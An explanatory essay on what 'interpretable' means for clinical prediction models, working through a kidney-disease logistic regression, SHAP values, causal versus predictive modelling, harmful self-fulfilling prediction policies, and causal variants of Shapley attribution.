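# Interpretability of clinical machine-learning models: what a descriptive model can and cannot tell clinicians

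## What clinical prediction models compute and what "interpretable" may mean

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will have some outcome within a stated time. SCORE2, for example, uses age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that counted 263 models in obstetrics and another that counted 606 for covid-19. Some models are points scores that fit on a card, while others are built by machine learning, in which a computer fits a flexible function, sometimes with millions of adjustable numbers, to patient records.

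Clinicians who receive a model's prediction often want to know how the model produced it, and developers often respond by calling the model interpretable. People who study these models disagree about what that word means. Some apply it only to models whose inputs cause the outcome. Others apply it to any formula of associations that a reader can follow from start to finish. A third group accepts a formula nobody can follow if a second program computes an explanation for it. A fourth considers the word too vague to base a requirement on and would test the model instead. All four groups are discussing the same kind of model, and the quickest way to understand it is to build a small one.

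### Fitting a model and reading its weights

Suppose a hospital has followed 4,000 patients for five years. A developer wants to predict kidney disease from two facts known at the start: whether the patient had hypertension and whether they were taking insulin.

| At the start | Patients | Kidney disease within five years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Hypertension only | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
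| Insulin only | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The standard tool for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It works with the odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their logarithm, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 while a log-odds can be any number at all. The developer writes

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

where H is 1 for a patient with hypertension and 0 otherwise, and I does the same for insulin. The b's are the weights, which statisticians call coefficients. Fitting the model means finding them. For any candidate set of weights, the computer can work out how probable the equation makes the outcomes that these 4,000 patients actually had, and it keeps the set that makes them most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. As Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, point out, the procedure makes no assumption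 about what causes what, and on its own it licenses no conclusion about causes either.

The weights here are b₀ = −2.20, b₁ = 0.54, b₂ = 0.68 and b₃ = 0.13. Because there are four groups and four weights, the equation reproduces the four observed risks exactly. Real models have far too many combinations of inputs for an exact fit, so their weights are a compromise across patients.

Exponentiating a weight gives an odds ratio, the form in which clinicians mostly see weights. Since e^0.54 is about 1.72, among patients not taking insulin, those with hypertension had 1.72 times the odds of kidney disease of those without it. Among insulin users, the extra term brings the sum to 0.67 and the odds ratio to 1.95. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* reports a model of high blood sugar in which a family history of diabetes has a weight of 0.558, and so an odds ratio of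 1.747 with the other inputs held fixed. An odds ratio is different from a change in risk, which also depends on the starting risk. With that family history, a risk that would otherwise be 10% becomes about 16%, and a risk of 50% becomes about 64%.

Each weight is interpreted with the other inputs held fixed, so its size and even its sign can depend on which other inputs the model includes. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026) fits an ordinary linear regression to simulated data on 200 adults and finds men 12.7 kg heavier than women. Adding height to the model reduces the figure to 9.8 kg, because men are taller and height accounts for some of the difference. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, which may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also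 has inputs for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Neither result is a mistake, because the two models compare different groups of people. Because weights depend on the other inputs in this way, Arnold and colleagues advise against even ranking the inputs of a prediction model by importance.

Whether the model predicts well is a separate question, which developers assess by measuring discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The kidney model has perfect calibration in its own data but an AUC of only about 0.63, so good calibration does not guarantee good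 discrimination. Efthimiou and colleagues warn that measuring performance on a model's own data overstates how well it predicts, especially when the model has many weights and was developed on few patients, and they recommend testing it on new patients.

### Transparent models, opaque models and Shapley values

Anyone with a calculator can follow the kidney model, which makes it transparent. Under Lipton's strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person could take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Meeting this standard doesn't depend only on the type of model. A linear equation with thousands of inputs fails, and so does a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network might do better than either. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, go further and call the division between "glass box"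 and "black box" a false dichotomy, because whether a model counts as one or the other depends on who is reading it. That seems right for models in the middle of the range, but no one can follow models at the far end, such as large neural networks, and these are what people usually mean by "opaque".

Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For complex models they propose SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one patient's prediction. Such explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them once the model exists.

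SHAP borrows from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, ask the reader to imagine a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up, and which must divide the profit fairly among them. The Shapley value pays each employee the average of what he or she adds to every possible group of colleagues. For a model, the inputs are the employees and the prediction is the profit:

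φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

D is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of D that excludes input i. The term v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest have a reference patient's values. The factorials weight each subset by the fraction of all input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

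With two inputs there are only two orderings, and each counts for half. The model predicts 10% for the reference patient, who has neither factor, and 30% for a patient with both. Adding hypertension first raises the prediction from 10% to 16%, a gain of 6 points. Adding it after insulin raises the prediction from 18% to 30%, a gain of 12 points, so its average contribution is 9 points. Insulin adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its contribution is 11 points. The two contributions add up to the 20-point difference between the patients' predictions.

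Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of treating missing inputs, no other additive division has all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's contribution does not fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. However, the division does not show interactions between inputs. Hypertension alone added 6 points and insulin alone added 8, so the other 6 of the 20 points appear only when a patient has both. The method assigns half of those 6 points to each input, and a clinician who sees "9 and 11" cannot tell that the inputs interact.

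The contributions also depend on the choice of reference. SHAP software commonly compares a patient with the average over a sample of patients. The average prediction in the hospital's data is 18.5%, and against that reference the same patient's contributions are 5.25 points for hypertension and 6.25 for insulin. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a linear model that includes gender as an input and uses a reference patient whose values are all zero. Being male contributes nothing if the model codes men as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model that codes them as 1.

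All these figures correctly describe the model. The software computes them by replacing one input value with another and running the model again. Chen and colleagues say the most common version of this method can count as an intervention on the model's inputs, but not on anything in the world that those inputs represent.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Statisticians have a vocabulary for this gap. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates three purposes for which people build models. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of a dataset in compact form. Predictive modelling aims at new observations. Explanatory modelling tests a causal hypothesis, and Shmueli keeps the word "explain" for that alone. The same regression can serve any of the three, but what counts as doing it well changes. The expected squared error of a prediction breaks up as

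expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error comes from noise that no model can remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance from fitting it to only a sample. A researcher testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, but one who wants accurate predictions tries to minimize the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more. Shmueli shows that a wrong model can therefore predict better than the correct one. Accurate prediction is thus weak evidence that a model represents the disease's structure correctly.

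Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, make similar distinctions but dislike calling the causal task "explanation", because a randomised trial can measure how much a drug helps even when nobody knows why it helps. They call the task counterfactual prediction, meaning predicting how things would be if the world had been different. In their examples, sorting women who have had strokes into classes is description, estimating a woman's chance of a stroke next year is prediction, and asking whether a statin would lower that chance is counterfactual prediction.

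Causal questions require more expert knowledge than prediction does. Once an expert has chosen the inputs and the outcome, an algorithm can do the rest of a prediction task, and researchers can measure its accuracy from the data. A causal question also requires someone who knows how the variables affect one another, and Hernán and colleagues insist that no score computed from observational data can confirm the answer. For example, a previous hospital stay may predict death from heart failure, but that doesn't show that admitting fewer patients would prevent deaths.

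Arnold and colleagues show how much prediction and causal estimation differ for people with cancer who may develop a dangerous blood clot. A published prediction model began with twenty candidate inputs and kept only tumour site and D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood after clotting has started. D-dimer can help predict a clot even though it does not cause one. Estimating how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot takes a different model. Under Arnold and colleagues' assumptions, that model must include age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, and exclude platelet count.

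Carriero and colleagues classify explanations of prediction models as description in Shmueli's scheme, whether the model is transparent or opaque. The model learned its patterns from patient records, so explaining how it works indirectly describes those records. The same equation can therefore be a prediction model for a clinician who uses its output and a descriptive model for one who reads its weights.

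### Three questions about one number

A clinician might ask how the model reached a predicted risk of 30% for the patient with hypertension who takes insulin. The equation gives −2.20 + 0.54 + 0.68 + 0.13 = −0.85, which converts to 30%, and anyone with the code can check the calculation. The clinician might instead ask what pattern in past patients the number reflects. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 developed kidney disease. The hospital's records can confirm this, but only other hospitals' records could show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

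The clinician might also ask what would happen if this patient stopped taking insulin, or if treatment lowered their blood pressure. Neither the equation nor the table contains the answer, which has to come from a trial or from an analysis that adds assumptions about causes.

Researchers draw such assumptions as a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to each variable it directly affects. Most problems come from three arrangements of these arrows. Carriero and colleagues built a simulated kidney-disease model around the three and give a clinical example of each.

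- Diabetes damages the kidneys and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes insulin and kidney disease go together even if neither affects the other.
- Smoking raises blood pressure, which in turn harms the kidneys. Hypertension is here a mediator, a step on the way from cause to outcome.
- Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital. Hospital admission is a collider, a common effect. Among inpatients, a young person must have had some reason to be there, and kidney disease is one, so hospital records can show more of it in the young even if age raises the risk in everybody.

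An analyst can use the diagram to decide what to adjust for. In the chemotherapy example, tumour size is a confounder because it influences both the decision to treat and the risk of a clot, so the analyst should adjust for it. Platelet count is a mediator, so holding it fixed would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Hernán and colleagues describe an example of this kind of mistake. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, and a careless adjustment for birthweight makes smoking look protective.

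The two kinds of probability are written differently. P(Y|X=x) is the probability of the outcome Y among people who happen to have the value x. P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when an outside intervention sets X to x, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) takes this definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The difference shows up in the hospital's 2,000 patients without hypertension. Suppose diabetes harms the kidneys and insulin does not. All 1,000 insulin users have diabetes, and 18% of them develop kidney disease. Of the 1,000 non-users, 200 have diabetes and the same 18% risk, giving 36 cases, and the other 800 have an 8% risk, giving 64. That is 100 cases in 1,000, so P(kidney disease | no insulin) is 10%, as in the table.

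Now suppose that someone withdraws insulin from all 2,000 patients. The group still includes 1,200 people with diabetes and 800 without, so P(kidney disease | do(no insulin)) is 0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 8% = 14%, the same as the rate before anyone intervened. Stopping the insulin would have prevented no kidney disease, and it would have hurt the patients in other ways.

The fitted model has no input for diabetes. It gives insulin a weight of 0.68 and, for the patient with both factors, a contribution of 11 points. The table, the weight and the 11 points could all have been the same if insulin had been poisoning the kidneys and diabetes had been harmless.

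### One word for three answers

Writers use "interpretable" to describe an answer to any of these questions. In 2016, Lipton found that the term already had several meanings in the literature. In some papers it meant that a person can grasp how the model works, in others it meant that the model can yield further useful information, and some tied it to finding causal structure in data.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the first sense in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers in which interpretability concerns how a model works. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) use the second in *Interpretable machine learning*, where the term means extracting relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. They treat causal inference as a related but distinct subject. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) defines the term broadly enough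 to include insight into the data, the model or its output. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), the available methods mainly explain the trained model, and they show only a little about the training data and even less about the world that produced it.

Recent clinical papers switch between these senses of "interpretable", sometimes within a few paragraphs. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) call an infection model interpretable because SHAP broke its predictions into contributions from each input. They also write that interpretability can turn predictions into clinical insights. They then propose a causal plausibility check, which a model fails if its explanations rest mainly on inputs with no plausible mechanism, but they warn that SHAP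 values are not evidence of causal effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after assisted reproduction, uses the word in its title because it applies SHAP. It cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not show that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth.

These authors explicitly distinguish a change in a model's prediction from the effect of treating a patient, but ordinary phrasing can blur the two. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, match the question of how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients to a plot of the model's output as one input varies. The plot does answer that question, but a reader who overlooks the word "predicted" may think the question is about treatment.

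## The case for models built on causal variables

A doctor who asks why a patient's predicted risk is 30% usually wants to lower it. Suppose the answer is that the patient takes insulin. If insulin harms the kidneys, the doctor has something to change. But if taking insulin is only a sign that the patient has diabetes, stopping it would not protect the kidneys and may harm the patient. On this view, a model is interpretable to clinicians only if its variables are causes of the outcome. A list of weights can be short, correct and easy to follow, as the kidney model's is, without showing a doctor what to do.

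Hilden and Habbema wrote in 1987 that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action", a line quoted in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians may also already read prediction models causally. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes users of QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk calculator, who enter a lower body mass index to see how much a patient would gain by losing weight. But the figure it returns is the risk for people who were lighter to begin with. The evidence for this habit is only anecdotal, though Sperrin and colleagues suspect that it is widespread.

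### Karimi's two theorems

The most formal defence of the causal view is Karimi's position paper of March 2026. Karimi sorts the questions that people ask of explanation methods into three pairs:

- What explains the distribution of the data, and what underlying factors generate them?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did the model make this decision, and why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

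Karimi answers all six with a structural causal model. This is a causal diagram with an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution for the noise. Suppose that systolic blood pressure = 120 + 10 × smoker + noise. Drawing the noise many times reproduces the distribution of the data, and setting "smoker" to 0 for everybody shows the effect of an intervention. The model can also answer a counterfactual question about one person, such as what pressure a smoker with a reading of 145 would have had as a non-smoker. The analyst calculates that this person's noise term is 15, keeps it, changes "smoker" to 0, and gets 135.

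Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model implies. The first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions. This holds if the diagram has no loops, there are no unmeasured confounders, and the noise variables are well defined. The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary. Any model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the noise, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. This also requires that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions.

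That assumption leaves little to prove. A rival model differs from the true one, so by assumption it gives a different answer somewhere, and by definition that answer is wrong. The assumption is also slightly too strong. If the noise in the blood pressure equation is symmetric around zero, changing "+ noise" to "− noise" produces a different equation with the same predictions, effects and counterfactuals. Karimi foresees the complaint that the theorems are tautological, and replies that they define an ideal, much as statisticians define a best possible classifier that they can only approximate. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that a clinician needs the ideal. The second theorem concerns somebody who wants exact answers to all six questions, whereas a doctor deciding about a statin wants only the risk with it and the risk without it.

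The first theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in medicine. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, and damaged kidneys raise blood pressure, creating a causal loop. An analyst can break the loop by treating each year's blood pressure as a separate variable, but this requires repeated measurements. Unmeasured confounders are harder to deal with, because doctors prescribe partly based on how ill a patient looks, and much of what they see is never recorded.

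Researchers also have to find the true causal model. Karimi acknowledges that the sample size needed for this grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that even unlimited data often can't determine which of several causal diagrams is correct. For example, a chain of arrows from smoking to blood pressure to kidney disease implies the same pattern of associations as the reverse chain. Any doctor can rule out the reverse chain, but the direction of causation is harder to determine for most relationships between variables in a medical record.

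My main doubt would be about what the causal model is a model of, except that Karimi partly settles it.

 

The paper distinguishes the prediction program from the world it makes predictions about, and it assigns questions about internal workings to a causal model of the program. For the kidney model, that causal model is the equation, which a reader can follow without knowing whether insulin harms the kidneys. Yet Karimi's proof of necessity for the question of how a model turns inputs into outputs relies on hidden common causes of input and output, and on outcomes that cause their own predictors. Both can distort an estimate of what insulin does to the kidneys, but they cannot arise inside a program that computes its output from its inputs.

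The theorems therefore support the claim that answering questions about disease and treatment requires causal knowledge, but not the broader claim that only causal variables make a model interpretable. Answering questions about the program requires knowledge of the program itself. Karimi reaches a similar conclusion, writing that explanations built on associations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user is trying to do.

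### How an accurate model can do harm

The best evidence for the causal view comes from the common use of predictions to decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the centre to use less of it because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep it for the patients who will live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

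In an illustrative example, the centre sees 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours and 1,000 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive with or without it. The model predicts 40% and 70% because it learns from the centre's past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

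| Policy | Fast-growing: survivors | Slow-growing: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 400 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.65 |
| Treat if predicted survival is above 50% | 200 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 900 | 0.75 |

With a single yes-no input, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones. Under the old policy these shares are 700/1,100 and 600/900, which average 0.65. Under the new policy they are 700/900 and 800/1,100, which average 0.75. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because withdrawing radiotherapy caused 200 more deaths among the patients the model predicted would do badly. The patients who still receive radiotherapy get the side effects, but the treatment does not improve their survival.

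van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the numbers. They consider a yes-no input, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy of treating whichever group has the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If treatment never lowers that probability in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This holds however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand. Whether the new policy is harmful is a separate matter, which depends on whether it withdraws a treatment that works or introduces one that does damage. In their simulations, harmful policies with a rising AUC appeared at ordinary treatment effects, and did not require the effect to differ much between the groups.

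A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose the centre had been treating nobody, and used the model to offer radiotherapy to the patients with the worst prognosis. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would rise from 20% to 40%, saving 200 people, but the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65. A hospital that judged its models by AUC alone would scrap this policy and keep the earlier one, which caused 200 deaths.

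The proof covers a simple setting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous inputs and mixed past policies to later work, though real hospitals nearly always have mixed policies. But one counterexample refutes the assumption that a model that keeps predicting well must be beneficial. Clinicians also use this kind of policy in practice. They use the Manchester score, a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, although van Amsterdam and colleagues offer no evidence that it has hurt anyone.

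A calibration check, which compares predicted with observed survival in each group, would reveal more than the AUC does. In the example, it would show that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, although the model predicts 40%. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group, the treatment policy did not change or the treatment makes no difference. A model that remains perfectly calibrated has therefore neither improved nor worsened outcomes.

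Lost calibration is harder to interpret, because a beneficial policy or a change in which patients the centre admits also causes it. The direction of the error can suggest harm, as when survival falls below prediction in a group that has just lost its treatment, but the hospital has to know that the treatment changed to recognise this. A common response to poor calibration is to refit the model to recent patients. Here the refitted model would predict 20% and 70%, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.75. Later checks would therefore show no problem, even though using the model would continue to direct radiotherapy away from the people it helps.

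This example is often a better argument for studying treatment effects than for restricting a model's inputs. Tumour growth is plausibly a cause of death, and a model with one input and two possible outputs is fully transparent. The predictions misled the centre because they applied only to patients who received radiotherapy, but the centre used them to decide who should receive it. It needed two predictions for each patient: 40% with treatment and 20% without for a fast-growing tumour, and 70% either way for a slow-growing one.

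### Causal blind spots

Van Geloven and colleagues use published models to show the problem with an obvious way to get two predictions, which is to include treatment as an input and run the model twice, once with "yes" and once with "no".

PREDICT is a model of five-year cardiovascular risk, fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One input is whether the patient takes medication to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes this medication, and has a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, the model predicts a risk of 15%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, but this does not show that she would be safer without the medication. People who take it have often had a diagnosis of hypertension, a confounder that raises their risk and that the model does not include.

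A model can also mislead because of who is in the data. Several models of patients with heart conditions associate obesity with lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart trouble, so patients who developed it without being obese are more likely to have had some other, perhaps genetic, cause, which may be deadlier. Having a heart condition is a collider here, and gaining weight would not remove that other cause. A preprint of the same article, *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), describes a subtler case in UK Biobank, a research database that only 5.5% of invited people joined. The developers of a head and neck cancer model built on it suggested that dentists use the predictions to discuss smoking, alcohol and fresh fruit with patients. If both healthy habits and biological risk influenced who volunteered, some of the apparent benefit of those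 habits may be a result of that selection.

The last of these problems is mediation. A model fitted to the records of 17 million adults in the United Kingdom estimated a lower rate of death from covid-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so the weight for smoking left out much of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers in France took the result as evidence that smoking was protective and nearly left smokers out of the measures to shield vulnerable people.

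According to the preprint by van Geloven and colleagues, switching the treatment input is legitimate only if the other inputs remove all confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the selection of patients has not itself created an association. Developers generally choose inputs because they improve prediction, so a model that meets these conditions does so by luck. The preprint adds that measures of variable importance for machine-learning models can be misread in the same way as weights.

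Models that leave out treatment have the same difficulty. Some developers fit their model only to untreated patients, but in the PREDICT example this would again yield a risk of about 11%, because the untreated patients are still the healthier ones. One review found 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All included only patients already on the machine, yet 11 aimed to inform decisions about starting it. Other developers ignore treatment, and their models predict risk under whatever care was usual at the time. QRISK3, a version of the British calculator, helps doctors decide who should start a statin, but some people in its data began taking statins during the follow-up, so a patient's predicted risk may be low because similar patients were later given statins.

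### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

What the doctor in all these cases wants is a prediction under intervention. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Decision Making*, write it as

Pr(Yᵃ = 1 | X)

where X stands for the patient's characteristics and Yᵃ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment option a. The first task is to say what a is, which is less simple than it sounds. One of their examples is a woman with a high-risk pregnancy who is choosing at the start of labour between a caesarean section and a vaginal delivery. "Vaginal delivery" could mean no caesarean whatever happens, or it could mean no caesarean for the next hour and the hospital's usual practice after that. The second meaning is closer to the choice she actually faces. But a risk that assumes usual practice will be valid only in hospitals whose practice resembles that of the hospital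 in the data.

The insulin example from the previous section shows how estimation can work. Of the 2,000 patients without hypertension, 1,200 have diabetes, and 200 of these, or one in six, don't take insulin. To estimate the risk if nobody took insulin, the analyst counts each of these 200 as six people with diabetes, so their 36 cases of kidney disease become 216. The 800 patients without diabetes never take insulin, so each counts once, and they add 64 cases. The total is 280 cases in 2,000 people, the same 14% as before. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment the patient received.

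The 14% is an average over people with and without diabetes. For a patient with diabetes, the risk is 18% whether or not they take insulin. If the model's users cannot enter diabetes status, they will get the 14% even though the analyst needed diabetes status to calculate it. The variables that remove confounding can differ from those a clinician has at the bedside.

Estimates of this kind rest on three assumptions. Consistency means that the treatment patients had in the data is the same one the prediction is about. This is plausible for a statin at a given dose but doubtful for "a lower body mass index", which a person can reach by diet, surgery or illness. Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients who are alike on the measured variables had the same underlying risk. No analysis of the same data can confirm this. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance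 of each option. It fails in the insulin example, where no patient without diabetes took insulin, so the data cannot show what insulin would do to such patients.

Luijken and colleagues point out that positivity is a stricter requirement for predictions under intervention than for studies of average effects, because it must hold for every combination of confounders and predictors together, rather than of the confounders alone. Ten yes-no variables make 1,024 combinations, and an analyst who doesn't have both treated and untreated patients in each one must collect more data or rely on an equation to fill the gaps.

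Randomised trials avoid the confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a compromise by Xu and colleagues, who fixed the effect of statins at the value found in trials and estimated the rest of a cardiovascular model from patient records. This replaces the assumption of exchangeability for statins with the assumption that the trial result applies to ordinary patients, and it ignores the uncertainty in that result.

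Checking the predictions is even harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Xu and colleagues adjusted the survival times in their test data for the effect of statins, but they assumed the same effect as in the model, so the test could not have detected an error in that assumption. Sperrin and colleagues consider validation perhaps the most pressing obstacle to wider use of these models.

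### Shapley values with a causal diagram

Some researchers want to keep the familiar format of one number per input but add causal knowledge to the calculation. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) start with a version of the Shapley value that describes the data directly. It uses E[Y | S], the average outcome among patients who share the known values S, instead of a model's output.

Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the simulation,

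glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has the disease. But suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate little (30 on the carbohydrate scale), the equation implies a 97% probability of diabetes. At 60 the probability is 21%, and at 90 it is 0.2%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative contribution, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing noise from the glucose reading, which is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it.

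Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other inputs instead of observing them. The contribution of an input X in the context S becomes

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting the glucose reading to 130 by hand would break its link to both breakfast and diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate would then tell us nothing about the disease, so the cc-Shapley value for carbohydrates is zero. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective against type 2 diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reverse the sign. Martin and Haufe's only test on real data concerns proteins in cells, not patients.

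Even the corrected values do not measure the effects of treatment. The cc-Shapley method intervenes on the context but only observes the input whose importance it measures. This is deliberate, since glucose is a consequence of diabetes, and a method that intervened on every input would assign it no importance. The glucose reading gets a large value under cc-Shapley, as a good diagnostic test should, but changing the reading would not cure diabetes.

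Martin and Haufe's method generally requires a diagram from an expert. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn one from the data in *Causal SHAP*. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, deletes the link between any two that are independent given some of the others, and works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates how strong each link is. Causal SHAP multiplies each input's contribution by that input's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so they still add up to the prediction.

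In one of Ng and colleagues' simulations, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and smoking 3.24, while Causal SHAP gave coffee zero. The results on real patients are much weaker. They added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP reached an AUC of 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best rival methods. Those differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. The test also measures only how well the inputs predict, so even a clear win would not have shown that the causal diagram was right.

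Zero is the right value for coffee's effect on lung cancer, but the model may well have used coffee to make its predictions. Causal SHAP gives zero to any input with no causal path to the outcome, however heavily the model relies on it, so someone checking the model for that kind of reliance would miss it. Ordinary SHAP shows that reliance but can mislead readers about what causes the disease. A single number per input cannot describe both the input's influence on the model and its effect on the disease when the two differ.

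### How much of the diagram a decision needs

Both methods assume that there are no hidden confounders, and Martin and Haufe concede that finding a valid diagram is usually hard. This is the main objection to the causal position as a whole. For most diseases nobody has a diagram that others would accept, and even a good one seldom justifies a causal reading of more than one variable in a model. Each variable has its own confounders. An analyst who wants the effect of insulin on the kidneys has to adjust for diabetes. One who wants the total effect of diabetes must not adjust for insulin, because insulin is one of its consequences, and has to adjust for the causes of diabetes instead. A model with twenty inputs would need twenty such arguments, all of them satisfied by the same set of inputs. (Reading every weight in a regression table as an effect is a common mistake for this reason.)

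Sperrin and colleagues also worry that most research has dealt with one intervention at a time. A doctor who prescribes a statin may recommend exercise, a better diet and quitting smoking as well, so even "the risk without treatment" is undefined until someone specifies which treatments are left out.

Defenders of causal prediction reply that doctors can make a treatment decision without a complete causal diagram. To decide about a statin, a doctor needs to know the statin's effect, but the model's other inputs can be markers rather than causes. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the predictors separately from the variables that remove confounding. Karimi also accepts partial diagrams, provided that analysts test how much their conclusions change when the diagram is slightly wrong. Sperrin and colleagues argue that clinicians already use ordinary models as if they were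 causal and are unlikely to stop when told to, so it is better to give them an estimate whose assumptions are explicit.

This is a good reply, but accepting it means dropping the claim that every variable in an interpretable model must be a cause. A model that predicts risk with and without a statin can include any marker that doctors measure before the decision, as long as the analyst has properly estimated the statin's effect. Whether removing the markers would help a model predict in new hospitals is a separate question. The reply is also compatible with using purely descriptive models when nobody intends to change the risk. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of palliative care, where a family may want to know what is likely to happen so that they can prepare.

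## The case for transparent models of associations

A family considering palliative care can use a prediction whose inputs are all markers, but they and the doctor still need to know when to distrust it. Defenders of transparent models think the best way to find out is to look at the whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a transparent one predicts equally well.

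For Rudin, an interpretable model is usually one whose form the developer has restricted. It might use only a few inputs, add up separate terms, or never predict a lower risk as a particular input rises. Causal structure is only one such restriction, so a formula made entirely of markers can be interpretable.

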